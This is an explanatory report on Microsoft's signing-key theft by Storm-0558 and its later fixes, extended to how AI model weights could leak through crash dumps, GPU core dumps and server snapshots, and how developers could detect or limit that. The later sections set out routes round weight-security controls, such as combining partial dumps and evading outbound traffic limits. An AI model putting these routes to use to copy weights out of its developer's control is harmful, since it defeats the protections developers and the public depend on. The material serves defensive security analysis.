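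On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to establish the causes of major cyber incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*). The board would have no regulatory power and could not assign legal liability. It would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). Publishing the criteria would answer the complaint that the old Board chose its cases without clear rules.

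Neither bill fits the 2023 breach perfectly. As Johnson describes it, Markey's board would investigate hacks led by AI agents, so another key theft by human intruders would fall outside its main scope. The House bill covers major cyber incidents of any kind but would place the new board inside CISA.

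## What has Microsoft changed, and would the changes close the gap?

Microsoft has moved its signing keys into hardware security modules (HSMs), automated their replacement and put nearly all its signing machines on processors that hide their memory from the host computer. A key stolen today should stop working far sooner than the 2016 key did. It is less clear whether the changes would stop a key from leaking through a crash dump, or let Microsoft reconstruct the theft afterwards. Most of the evidence for the changes comes from Microsoft.

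### What Microsoft has reported

The changes are part of Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative. According to Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024), the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers had worked on it by then. Further reports followed in April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. The table draws on the September 2024 report and on Microsoft's online summaries of the later ones.

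| Change | Latest figure | When Microsoft reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys generated and stored in HSMs | All current consumer and enterprise access-token keys in the public and US government clouds | September 2024 |
| Automatic key rotation | The same keys, with no human involvement | September 2024 |
| Consumer signing on confidential virtual machines | The whole service | April 2025 |
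| Enterprise signing on confidential virtual machines | About 95% of signing machines | November 2025 |
| Two-year retention of identity audit logs | In place | September 2024 |
| Two-year retention across production systems | Six of seven major log categories meet the minimum | November 2025 |
| Limits on production crash dumps | Programme to restrict access complete | September 2024 |

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), its summary of the July 2026 report, has no newer figure for signing keys or log retention. The overview page, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), says that three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress, without naming them. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives. If there were still 28 in July 2026, the other ten had made less progress.

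Russinovich (2026), the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, listed the "XKMS Token Signing Service" as 100% on confidential computing in his industry conference slides, *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*. This may be a newer figure for enterprise signing, but he did not say there which tokens the service signs, so the November 2025 figure is still the latest that clearly refers to enterprise keys.

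The remaining 5% could matter more than its size suggests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 machines sign with the same key and ten of them still run on ordinary hardware. An accident that strikes one machine at random has a one in twenty chance of hitting one of those ten, but an intruder who can choose a machine will choose one of them.

### How an HSM protects a key

An HSM is a separate device that can create a key and keep it inside. In the strictest arrangement, a server sends the device the hash of a token, and the device returns the signature. With the toy key from earlier, the server sends 4, and the device computes 4^7 mod 33 and returns 16. The secret number 7 never enters the server's memory. If the server crashes at that moment, a full dump might contain 4 and 16, which anyone who sees the token could work out.

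An intruder who took over the server could still use the device to sign forged tokens, but only while they had access, and the device could log every request. If the key had been held in such a device, Storm-0558 could not have taken it away and used it two years later.

Microsoft does not appear to use its HSMs in this strict way. Its September 2024 report describes using them to generate, store and rotate signing keys, but does not say that they make the signatures. Microsoft's undated white paper *Secure Identities* also promises to protect keys "in memory" by running the signing processes on confidential computing. If the HSM made every signature, the key would not be in the signing machine's memory and would need no protection there. Most likely, the HSM stores the key and releases it to machines that sign with it.

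Such a design saves time, because a service that signs tokens for a large share of the world's office workers would otherwise have to send a request to a device and wait for the reply for each token. Microsoft has since built its own HSM chips into Azure's servers, which it said in November 2025 would avoid both the delay and the exposure of keys. The chips could make strict HSM signing feasible for tokens, but Microsoft has not said that it uses them for that.

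Even an HSM that only stores keys blocks some of the ways the 2016 key could have leaked. Microsoft explains in the white paper that key management was manual when it created that key. An engineer ran a key-creation program from a secure workstation, then copied the private half into encrypted storage. Microsoft concedes that somebody could have saved or copied a key incorrectly. Such a mistake is a plausible source of the "operational errors" in its leading hypothesis, and would not require a crash dump. Under the new system no engineer handles the key, so there should be no stray file for an attacker to find.

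If Microsoft had moved its old keys into HSMs, copies made before the move would still have worked. It avoided this problem by replacing the keys. It reported that all its current access-token signing keys in the two clouds had been generated in the new system.

### How a confidential virtual machine works

Cloud providers run many customers' systems on one physical computer, called the host, by dividing it into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The host manages these virtual machines and can normally read all their memory, so a fault or an intruder on the host could expose a key in any of them.

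A confidential virtual machine prevents the host from reading its memory. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that the host does not have, and decrypts the data only when the virtual machine uses it. Anyone on the host who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

The machine also has to prove that it deserves the signing key. In the general design that Russinovich sets out, this takes four steps:

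1. The machine produces evidence of its hardware and the software it has started.
2. An attestation service, which checks such evidence, returns a result.
3. The machine presents the result to the system that guards the key.
4. That system releases the key from the HSM if the result satisfies its policy.

An ordinary server that requested the key would fail the check. A confidential machine running altered software would also fail, if the evidence covered the altered part.

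Neither the encryption nor the check protects against a dump made by the virtual machine's own operating system, because the processor decrypts memory for that operating system as it does for the signing program. If the signing program crashes and the operating system saves the program's memory in the usual way, the file can contain the key in readable form. Microsoft described this kind of dump in its September 2023 account.

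| Event | Key in an ordinary server's memory | Key in a confidential machine's memory | HSM makes each signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody copies the host's memory | Key exposed | Key encrypted | No key to copy |
| The virtual machine's own operating system dumps the signing program | Key exposed | Key exposed, unless the program keeps it in specially protected memory | No key to copy |
| An intruder takes full control of the virtual machine | Intruder can copy the key | Intruder can probably copy the key, with the same exception | Intruder can request signatures but not copy the key |

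Microsoft may have covered the exception. In April 2025, it said it had moved its signing keys to HSMs and to "virtualization-based security in Windows". This feature sets aside a region of memory that the rest of Windows cannot read. If the signing program uses its key only inside that region, an ordinary dump of the program should not include the key. Microsoft did not say whether it kept this protection when it moved signing to confidential machines, or whether it had tested what a dump contains.

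Russinovich describes two levels of protection. An organisation can move an existing program onto confidential machines unchanged, which protects its data from the surrounding infrastructure. With more work, it can design the program so that data never leaves the protected boundary. Only the second approach deals with a crash dump sent to engineers, because the dump crosses that boundary. He discusses the token signing service in the part of his talk about the second approach, which is some reason to think Microsoft has considered the problem, though his slides do not mention dumps.

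Russinovich also describes a newer control, a "virtual data diode", which limits where a protected machine can send data over the network. It is meant to stop data leaving even after an intruder has taken over the service. On signing machines, it would block crash dumps from leaving as well as any data an intruder tried to send out. He does not say that Microsoft has applied it to them.

### Is there now a ban on moving crash dumps?

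Microsoft has described its limits on crash dumps in three ways that are not equivalent. In the March 2024 note, it said its rules now prohibited moving dumps out of the signing environment. In the white paper, it planned to isolate its key management systems completely, with changes to prevent "automated crash dump captures". In September 2024, it reported that it had "completed a program to restrict access to production environment crash dumps".

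The plan in the white paper would be the best protection, because a dump that doesn't exist can't leak. But engineers would lose evidence they use to find rare faults, and the word "automated" would still allow an engineer to make a dump on purpose. The September 2024 measure is broader, since it covers the whole production environment, but it restricts access to dumps, so they would still exist and some people could open them. Microsoft's online summaries of its three later reports do not mention crash dumps, from confidential machines or any others.

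A ban also depends on people obeying it. Microsoft acknowledged in the September 2024 report that developers and operators tend to "work-around" a security requirement that gets in their way. An engineer facing an outage, with the only useful dump locked in production, has a strong reason to work around the ban. Microsoft's general proposal is to make the secure way the convenient one. For dumps, that would mean good debugging tools inside the production network, so that nobody needs to take the file elsewhere.

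Scanning is still a weak second barrier. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) gives a rate of 99.5% for detecting and fixing live secrets in code. That rate is little evidence of how well scanning works on crash dumps, where a key is an unlabelled run of bytes.

### What happens to a thief who gets a key anyway

Replacing signing keys regularly would do the most to prevent a repeat of the 2023 intrusion. Microsoft wrote in the white paper that it would soon replace all keys at least every four weeks. If it had done so in 2021, and servers had stopped accepting signatures from old keys, a key taken in that year's compromise would have stopped working within about a month, long before Storm-0558's first known forgeries in May 2023.

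The September 2024 report confirms that Microsoft had automated key rotation but doesn't give the interval, so the four-week figure is a plan, not a reported result. Automation also carries a risk, since an automated system caused the March 2021 outage, and a company that suffers another such outage will be tempted to turn rotation off.

Four weeks is long enough for a thief who is already inside and knows what to look for. Against that thief, the other changes matter more:

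- **Common checking code.** The share of enterprise tokens for Microsoft's own applications that its standard software checks rose from 73% in September 2024 to 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% in November 2025. Moving everybody to one library prevents another flaw like the mail system's only if that library checks the issuer, and it leaves up to 6% of tokens to other code.
- **Forgery alerts.** Microsoft now puts private data into genuine tokens so that it can recognise forged ones. In September 2024 few services used this detection.
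- **Alerts on the key systems.** Staff get a page, an urgent message, whenever anyone interacts with the systems that hold signing keys. This should catch a thief who asks for a key, but not one who finds it in a dump.

Microsoft's objectives also include "stateful" validation, the strongest defence on the Board's list. In November 2025 Microsoft reported "high coverage for critical tokens" but gave no number and did not define "critical".

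Phishing-resistant logins covered 99.97% of Microsoft's user and device pairs by July 2026. They have limited relevance to this case because they do not stop an intruder who already controls a device from capturing a token there, as Storm-0558 did in 2021.

The consumer and enterprise systems now also share more components. Joy Chik, who ran identity at Microsoft, told TechTarget for *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* that the company had put the commercial side first and later realised that consumers needed the same security. With one token system, she said, it could strengthen both at once. Sharing a system removes the neglect that left the 2016 key active, but a mistake in that system could affect both kinds of account.

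### Does the two-year rule satisfy the Board?

Under the Board's rule, records of access to a key should be kept for at least two years after the key expires. Microsoft said in September 2024 that it had set a "two-year retention period for identity infrastructure security audit logs". It described the logs as "encompassing all security audit events throughout the lifecycle of current signing keys".

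This wording leaves open when the two years start. Microsoft may delete each record two years after writing it, in which case the logs covered the whole life of current keys in September 2024 only because those keys were new. Or it may keep all of a key's records for the key's whole life and two years after. Only the second practice matches the Board's rule.

If Microsoft rotates its keys often, the difference is small. Suppose it creates a key on 1 January 2025 and withdraws it on 29 January. If Microsoft deletes each record after two years, the record of the key's creation disappears on 1 January 2027. Under the Board's rule, the record would last until 29 January 2027.

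The fixed rule works only while keys are being rotated. If a key stayed in use from January 2025 until January 2030, the record of its creation would expire in January 2027, three years before servers stopped accepting the key.

A bigger gap is in which systems the logs cover. Microsoft applies the two-year minimum to its "production infrastructure and services", and the identity logs belong to the systems that sign tokens. The Board also asked for evidence from the corporate network, where Microsoft thinks the theft happened. The table gives no retention period for records of files that people open or copy there.

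Coverage within production was also incomplete. In November 2025 more than 72% of services fully met Microsoft's standard logging format. Microsoft planned to use AI to analyse the code of the remaining services and speed up adoption. Even with full adoption, the logs would record a dump from a signing machine only if the standard included that event.

Microsoft has not claimed to meet the Board's rule. In an appendix to the September 2024 report, it marked Recommendation 5, which covers records of key access, as "in progress".

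### What can ordinary customers now see?

Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had made Microsoft 365 audit logs available to all customers, without the expensive E5 licence that it had previously required. It had also added more types of log and extended the default free retention period from 90 days to 180.

The new retention period meets the Board's minimum of six months. The old one was already longer than the 30 days that limited the 2023 investigation, which suggests that the 30-day limit applied to different records. A victim like the Commerce Department would now have past logs to search, if the right log was collected. The September 2024 report does not list the logs by name, so customers should check that MailItemsAccessed, which revealed the intrusion, is included and switched on.

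A small organisation with nobody to analyse its logs still benefits from having them, because investigators can search them after someone else raises the alarm, which the British could not do in 2023.

Outside companies whose applications accept Microsoft logins have gained less. In the white paper, Microsoft promised to build better logging into its free standard identity library for developers and to offer guidance on detecting forged tokens. Only companies that adopt the library and use the logs would benefit.

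Microsoft has also changed what it tells customers about flaws in its cloud. It used to publish an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, known as a CVE, only when customers had to act. It now does so for critical cloud flaws even when customers need do nothing, and had published 53 such entries in 2025 by November. This seems inconsistent with Brad Smith's defence of the late correction to the crash-dump post, that the news gave customers nothing to act on. However, the new practice covers flaws in products and does not oblige Microsoft to correct a mistaken account of an investigation.

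### Who has checked these claims?

Outsiders have checked very little of this. Microsoft supplied all the figures for HSM storage, confidential machines, log retention and crash dumps, as well as the progress ratings in its appendix. It rated only two of the Board's recommendations complete, both about corporate culture, and 13 in progress. It listed Recommendation 7, the annual check by CISA, as not applicable to cloud providers.

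Microsoft's red team, staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, has tested some of the work, and Microsoft wrote in April 2025 that it had added protections for its signing keys in response to the team's research. That suggests the arrangement of September 2024 still had weaknesses worth fixing, which is normal, but Microsoft did not publish what the team found. In the same post, it said the changes addressed the routes it "suspect[s]" Storm-0558 used. That wording is fair, because Microsoft does not know how the key was stolen and so cannot test whether it has closed the right route.

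Press coverage offers more opinion than evidence. Security specialists quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* thought Microsoft had made important changes to its policies and accountability but had more to do. They were responding to Microsoft's September 2024 report, not auditing its systems.

The storage hardware does get an independent check. Microsoft says its HSMs are validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic devices, and accredited laboratories do the testing. The validation does not cover the machines to which an HSM releases a key, or whether engineers can make a dump there.

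Outsiders could also check key rotation without Microsoft's help. Anyone who saves copies of its public key list can see when each key is added and removed, as Wiz did for the 2016 key. Regular copies would show whether Microsoft replaces its keys every four weeks, and would reveal another forgotten key long before it was seven years old. They would not show where Microsoft stores the private keys or who has copied one.

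## Could AI model weights leave memory in the same way?

Model weights could leave memory in a dump, because a program that runs an AI model keeps them there in readable form, much as a signing service keeps its key. NVIDIA, whose chips run many of the largest models, documents several tools that copy the chips' memory to a file. No AI developer has publicly reported losing weights this way, so the comparison with the 2016 key is inferred from how the systems work. The mechanism is similar, but the weights of a very large model take up about 500 million times as much space as a key.

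### From storage to accelerator memory

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 1 TB of weights. The developer keeps them in encrypted files. When a server starts, it reads the files, decrypts them in its ordinary memory (host memory) and copies the weights to its GPUs, the accelerator chips that do the model's arithmetic. To answer a question, the GPUs multiply the weights by numbers that represent the question, which isn't practical while the weights are encrypted.

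One GPU cannot hold 1 TB of weights. NVIDIA's B200 has roughly 190 GB of memory, so a server might divide the weights among eight B200s, at 125 GB each. Each GPU can hold either some whole layers of the model or a slice of every layer. The serving software usually uses the remaining memory as a cache for conversations in progress. A popular model runs on many such servers at once, each with a complete copy of the weights.

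Weights do not always pass through host memory. NVIDIA describes faster paths that move them directly from storage to a GPU, or from one GPU to another.

The table separates the documented behaviour of each tool from the assumptions needed to turn it into a leak.

| What writes memory to a file | Where the weights are | Documented behaviour | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host crash dump | Host memory, while a model loads or sleeps | The dump includes the program's working memory | The weights are in that memory when the program crashes |
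| GPU core dump after a fault | GPU memory | Off by default; if on, it includes all the memory it can reach unless someone excludes it | Engineers switch it on where real weights are running |
| GPU core dump on request | GPU memory | Off by default; if on, an engineer can trigger it without a crash | The same |
| Snapshot of a running server | GPU memory, then host memory, then shared storage | The snapshot includes the weights | Developers of the largest models use such tools |
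| Copy for debugging | Anywhere | None | Engineers copy weights or dumps to test machines |

### Host memory

A signing service needs its key in host memory all day, but a model server may need the weights there only while it loads them. If loading takes three minutes and the server then runs for 30 days, a host crash at a random moment would fall within the loading period about one time in 14,000. Crashes are not random, though, because a wrong setting or a damaged file often makes a server fail at startup, just after it has read the weights.

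Weights can also return to host memory. vLLM, widely used open-source software for running language models, can put a model to sleep, which frees the GPU by moving the weights into buffers in host memory. NVIDIA found that these buffers took up more than 120 GiB for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. The buffers are anonymous shared memory, which several programs can use and which does not correspond to a file on disk. Linux includes such memory in a process dump by default, so a crash while the model is asleep would probably write out the whole model. NVIDIA's driver may mark the buffers for exclusion, but NVIDIA does not say so in its description.

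### GPU core dumps

An ordinary crash dump does not include GPU memory, because the operating system cannot access it. NVIDIA offers a separate GPU core dump. When a task on the GPU tries to use memory it isn't allowed to, NVIDIA's driver can save the GPU's state to a file that engineers can open in a debugger.

GPU core dumps are off by default, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* manual. If an engineer turns them on and changes nothing else, the dump includes every region of memory the driver can reach, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. Weights in that memory could therefore end up in a dump when someone is trying to find a bug.

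Kaichao You (2025), in *CUDA Core Dump*, explains why vLLM's developers need GPU core dumps. A GPU runs its queued tasks while the main program carries on, so an error often surfaces at a later, unrelated step and the error message points to the wrong place. A core dump shows which task failed. But for a large model that fills almost all GPU memory, a full dump runs to hundreds of GiB, which You considers impractical. The post therefore recommends settings that leave the memory out.

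You also advises against enabling the dumps in production, because they slow the GPU down, and suggests waiting until engineers can reliably reproduce the fault. Both pieces of advice are about speed and disk space, but they would protect weights too. Another suggestion, to save dumps to persistent storage, has the opposite effect. It is meant for the many jobs that run in containers, temporary environments whose files disappear when the job fails. But a dump in persistent storage can outlast the investigation it was for, as a forgotten copy of the 2016 key might have done.

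#### Leaving the weights out

Weights sit in what NVIDIA calls global memory, the GPU's large main store. According to NVIDIA's debugger manual, the setting leaves global memory out of the dump. According to its programming reference, the setting leaves out global data "that does not belong to any context", where a context is roughly one program's working state on the GPU. A model's weights belong to a context, so on a literal reading of the reference they would stay in the dump.

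The manual is probably right, since the reference also equates the full set of exclusions with an older setting that omits all GPU memory. A developer can check by filling the GPU's memory with a known pattern, forcing a crash and searching the dump for the pattern.

A program can set these exclusions itself, or tell the driver to log the error without writing a file. However, whoever starts the program can override both choices with environment variables, which are settings supplied from outside the program. If those variables are set before NVIDIA's software initialises, they permanently take precedence. An engineer who restarts a failing server with full dumps switched on therefore overrides the program's protection, perhaps without knowing it had any.

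#### Dumps that engineers may not expect

Engineers can also request a GPU core dump from a program that has not crashed. They enable the option in advance, then write to a named pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* recommends this for a program that has stopped responding, again with settings that leave memory out of the dump.

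NVIDIA lets several programs share a GPU through a common server. If one of them triggers a core dump, all the others fail too, and each also writes a dump if its own setting allows it. So a small faulty test program could unexpectedly cause a dump of a model that was working correctly.

Enabling GPU dumps also makes the host program crash by default after a fault, which can produce an ordinary host dump. The settings You recommends do not prevent this, even though You found that the host dump held little useful information. On a machine that may have weights in host memory, that dump could contain them while giving the engineer almost no help.

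NVIDIA's debugger can open the dump file on a computer without a GPU, such as an engineer's laptop on the corporate network. The driver can also pass the dump directly to another program, for example to compress it. A search for leftover files with NVIDIA's usual dump name would miss a copy that left this way.

### Snapshots of running servers

Snapshots are a bigger concern than crash dumps, because they copy the weights deliberately and as part of normal operations. Starting a model server from scratch can take several minutes, during which its expensive GPUs do nothing. In May 2026 NVIDIA described a tool, Dynamo Snapshot, that avoids the wait:

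1. An operator starts one server and lets it load the model.
2. NVIDIA's driver copies the GPU's state, including the weights, into host memory.
3. CRIU, an open-source tool that freezes and restores Linux programs, writes the whole program to shared storage.
4. New servers, possibly on other machines, restore that copy and continue from the moment of the freeze.

The snapshot of gpt-oss-120b was 129 GiB. NVIDIA's software improvements cut the time a server needed to read it back from 119 seconds to 15. At that speed, 1 TB would take less than two minutes, so the size of the weights does little to slow a thief down inside a data centre.

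Other companies already do this. Photoroom's *How we cut GPU cold starts from minutes to seconds* describes writing a checkpoint of a fully loaded program to a shared volume once and reusing it for every later start. Cerebrium hosts other firms' models, and its *Reducing GPU Cold Starts with Memory Snapshots* describes customers triggering a checkpoint, which Cerebrium's system writes to disk and uploads to storage.

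These examples do not show that the developers of the largest models take snapshots. The tool's documentation, NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers*, describes the feature as experimental. In August 2026 the tool reliably supported only models on a single GPU. Snapshots across several GPUs in one machine were "highly experimental", and those across several machines were still in development. The trillion-parameter model in the example needs at least six GPUs, so the tool could not reliably copy it, though a large developer could have built its own.

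Snapshots can also remain after the service they belong to is deleted. NVIDIA's system deletes automatic snapshots along with the service by default, but the operator can choose to keep them, and snapshots created separately have to be managed separately. The program that takes the snapshots runs with the highest privileges on each GPU machine, so an intruder who took it over could probably copy any model running there.

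The risk depends on who can read the shared storage. A developer might require two people to approve access to the weight files but let every engineer on the cluster read a snapshot containing the same weights. An experimental NVIDIA design could help by storing the weights separately from the rest of the snapshot. For gpt-oss-120b, this produces a 74 GiB file of weights and 6.7 GiB of program state. NVIDIA separated them for speed, but this would also let a developer control access to the weights more strictly than access to the rest. The design was still disabled in normal deployments in August 2026.

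### How does a stolen model differ from a stolen key?

#### Size

A private signing key takes up about 2 KB as a text file. The table shows how long a thief would need to send the key, or various sets of weights, over a steady connection.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signing key | 2 KB | 0.016 milliseconds | 1.6 milliseconds |
| The weights of gpt-oss-120b | 74 GiB | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
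| One GPU's share of the trillion-parameter model | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| All the weights of that model | 1 TB | 2 hours 13 minutes | 9 days |

No practical traffic limit could stop a key from getting out, but a limit can make a large model slow to steal. A thief could shorten the theft by storing the weights at lower precision. The example assumes eight bits per parameter, but gpt-oss-120b averages about five. At five bits, the trillion-parameter model would take about six days to steal at the slower rate.

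One dump may also hold only part of the model. A single secret prime is enough to rebuild the rest of an RSA key, but a dump from one of the eight GPUs holds only an eighth of the weights, which is not enough to run the model. However, a released model's weights stay the same, and a server normally divides them the same way each time it loads them. A thief could therefore combine dumps from different crashes, even months apart, into a complete copy.

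Large services also have many crashes. If a developer ran a model on 1,000 servers and each crashed once a year, there would be nearly three crashes a day. If the developer saved a dump each time, it would soon have many copies of every share of the model.

#### Revocation

Microsoft ended Storm-0558's use of the 2016 key by making its servers reject the key's signatures. A developer has no equivalent step for stolen weights, which run on any suitable hardware. Regular replacement, which limits the damage from a stolen key, does not help either, because releasing a new model does not disable the old one.

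A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, and especially as anybody can download comparable ones. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers say models with public weights are narrowing the gap between China and the United States. But if the developer had withheld some ability because it was dangerous, the thief would keep that ability for good. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

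#### Discovery

Storm-0558 could use its forged tokens only by presenting them to a server that trusted Microsoft's keys. That gave Microsoft records to search and the State Department a chance to notice odd activity in its mailboxes. A thief can run stolen weights on private machines, which the developer cannot monitor.

If a model's weights were stolen, its developer could not ban people who misused the stolen copy, because they would not need accounts to use it. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. It could do so because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees.

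The thief does need a server with six or more large GPUs to run the trillion-parameter model, which would deter a lone criminal more than a government. Unless the thief made the theft public, the developer's best chance of discovering it would be to detect the weights leaving. After the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft could study how Storm-0558 used the key even though it had no record of the theft. If a developer had no record of its weights leaving, the theft might never be investigated.

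#### Easier ways in

The weights already exist as files, and developers copy them to every server that runs the model. A thief who could read those files would not need a dump, so most thieves would probably try the files first. Dumps and snapshots become attractive when a developer guards the files closely but treats debugging data as ordinary data. Microsoft's rules in 2021 left a similar gap for crash dumps.

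### Preventing and filtering dumps

A developer can leave GPU core dumps off, disable host dumps on machines that handle weights, and prevent any engineer from changing either setting alone. Because environment variables override the program's own settings, the restriction has to cover whatever starts the program.

NVIDIA's driver can also call a function of the developer's choice before it collects any data for a dump, and the dump waits until that function finishes. The function could, for example, alert security staff before the dump file exists. This safeguard would not help if an intruder had already altered the program.

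If engineers need dumps, scanning them for weights should be easier than scanning them for keys, because the developer has the original weights to compare with. The developer can fingerprint, say, 10,000 short pieces chosen at random. A full dump of one GPU in the example would contain about 1,250 of them, so the scanner could miss most of these and still detect the weights. The fingerprints should come from GPU memory, since the loading software may convert or rearrange the weights after reading the file. Scanning works for accidental leaks but not against a thief who encrypts the dump first.

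Checking a file's size is a poor substitute for scanning its contents. NVIDIA's first snapshot of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was about 190 GiB. Nearly all of that was reserved cache space, and the weights took up only 1.2 GiB.

### Debugging without the real weights

Engineers can probably debug many GPU faults without the real weights. One example, from You, is a crash in vLLM that appeared with a new model, GLM-4.5V. The code assumed that two of the model's dimensions were equal, but in this model they differed. A model with random weights and the same dimensions should have crashed in the same way, and its dump would not have exposed the real weights.

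Other faults depend on the values themselves, such as when a calculation produces a number too large to store. Engineers can investigate these inside the protected environment, on machines that already hold the weights, and take out only a description of the fault. The dump is then no more exposed than the running model. It does need a deletion date, because the file, unlike the server's memory, remains after the server shuts down.

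### Limits on outbound traffic

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced what it called preliminary limits on outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the weights are so large that a thief has to send an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to finish sending out the weights before being noticed.

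The speed limit determines how much a thief gets before staff react. If staff take an hour, a thief would get 450 GB at 1 Gbit/s, nearly half of the trillion-parameter model. At 10 Mbit/s, the thief would get 4.5 GB, less than 0.5% of it.

A limit on outgoing traffic works for any way of getting the weights out of memory, including ones the developer has not thought of, provided that every connection out of the protected systems passes through it. The developer therefore doesn't have to list every possible route, which Microsoft could not be sure it had done with its 46 hypotheses.

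There are several ways around it:

- **Many servers at once.** If each of 100 servers may send 10 Mbit/s, together they can send 1 Gbit/s, and 1 TB takes 2 hours 13 minutes again. The limit has to apply to the total.
- **Traffic the service needs.** Suppose a large service writes a million word fragments a second, at four bytes each. Its answers alone take up 32 Mbit/s, and a thief who could replace all of them with weights would finish in about three days. The developer would notice long before that, because its customers would get no answers, but a thief who used a small part of the traffic over several months would be harder to spot.
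- **Approved transfers.** An engineer with permission to move dumps to a debugging environment may be exempt from the limit. If that environment is on the corporate network, the weights are then outside the protected area, as the 2016 key would have been in Microsoft's theory.
- **Physical removal.** A drive with room for 1 TB fits in a pocket.

Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to weights. This is a strong rule for stored files, but a crash dump can copy weights that a program has already loaded into memory, without anyone requesting access. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether the rule covers dumps and snapshots. In its full report on the new measures, it acknowledged that the first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

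### Confidential computing on accelerators

Confidential computing can protect both a virtual machine and the GPUs it uses. The host computer then cannot read the memory of either, and data travels between them encrypted. An HSM can hold the key to the weight files and release it only to a machine that proves it is running this way.

According to NVIDIA's debugger manual, GPU core dumps work in confidential mode only if the operator chooses a variant for developer tools. Operators can therefore prevent GPU core dumps by using the ordinary confidential mode. The check before the key's release could enforce use of the ordinary mode, if it covers which variant the GPU is running.

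The restriction covers only core dumps, so weights can still leave the machine in other ways. As with signing keys, the virtual machine's operating system, or an intruder who controls it, can copy any weights in its memory in readable form. Snapshots use a different driver function, which copies GPU memory into the virtual machine. The snapshot tool then writes that copy to storage. If this works in confidential mode, the copy is only as safe as the storage.

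### Why an HSM cannot hold weights in use

An HSM can make signatures itself because the calculation is short and uses a few hundred bytes of secret data. A language model uses many of its weights for each word fragment it writes. If the trillion-parameter model used all of them and wrote 50 fragments a second, a device running it would have to read 50 TB of weights every second. Many models use only some of their weights at a time, which lowers the figure, but a device fast enough to run them would still amount to a server full of GPUs.

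The closest equivalent is to treat that whole server as the sealed device. It would accept questions and return answers, but it would have no function for exporting its memory, and no engineer could log in. That is much more to seal than an HSM, with far more software that can go wrong, and engineers would lose most of the tools they now use to repair the server.

### Would these defences stop a group like Storm-0558?

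In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a report on securing model weights, partly to give developers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. It defined five security levels, of which level 3 should withstand criminal groups and insiders, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to withstand hackers working for leading states.

Anthropic's 2025 measures were mainly aimed at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, according to the company policy quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. The policy covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, and it excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Storm-0558 targeted an individual engineer at Affirmed Networks for that person's expertise, so the measures did not promise to stop a similar operation against Anthropic.

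Press reporting also suggests that leading developers are not ready for such a group. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, a group as skilled and patient as Storm-0558 could probably reach the weights at either company, with or without a dump.

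## What would records of access to model weights have to cover?

Records would have to cover every copy of the weights, including copies that software makes from memory. Otherwise, a developer could not work out how a group like Storm-0558 had stolen the weights. A log of who opened the weight files would not cover copies made afterward. The developer would also have to keep the records after retiring the model, because a stolen copy would still work.

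Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, companies promise to track stored copies of model weights and to limit where they decrypt them, but the code doesn't specify how long to keep records of access.

### A record for each route

For each route, the table lists the system best placed to record the event. A developer would still have to turn on logging there and keep the logs.

| Route | System that could record it | What the record would show | What a log of storage access alone would miss |
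|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weight files from storage | The storage system and the service that releases the decryption key | Account, file, time and amount read | What the reader did with the files afterwards |
| Loading the weights into accelerators | The software that runs the model | Model version, machine, start and end times | Machines that received the weights directly from another GPU |
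| Host crash dump | The operating system's list of dumps | Program, time and cause of the crash | The whole event |
| GPU core dump | A function that the GPU's driver calls before the dump | Whatever the developer programs it to report, such as the machine and the job | The whole event |
| Snapshot of a running server | The snapshot tool and the shared storage | Server, file size, destination and each later restore | The new copy and every server that starts from it |
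| Copy to a debugging system | The gateway between the two networks | Who moved the file, its name, size and destination | The whole event |
| Download from the debugging system | That system's file log and its outbound network log | Account, file, amount and destination | The theft itself |

Suppose a server reads the weights on 1 March and crashes on 3 March, leaving a 125 GB dump of one GPU. An engineer moves the dump to a debugging system on 4 March. An intruder downloads it through the engineer's account on 20 April. The log for the storage that holds the weights contains only the server's legitimate read on 1 March.

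The other systems record what else happened to the file, but each may use a different name for it. Investigators can match the entries if every system records the file's hash, a number computed from its contents. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, but compressing it does, so the compression tool has to record both the old hash and the new one. An intruder's own tools won't do that, so once an intruder uses them, investigators can trace the file only as far as the last tool the developer controls.

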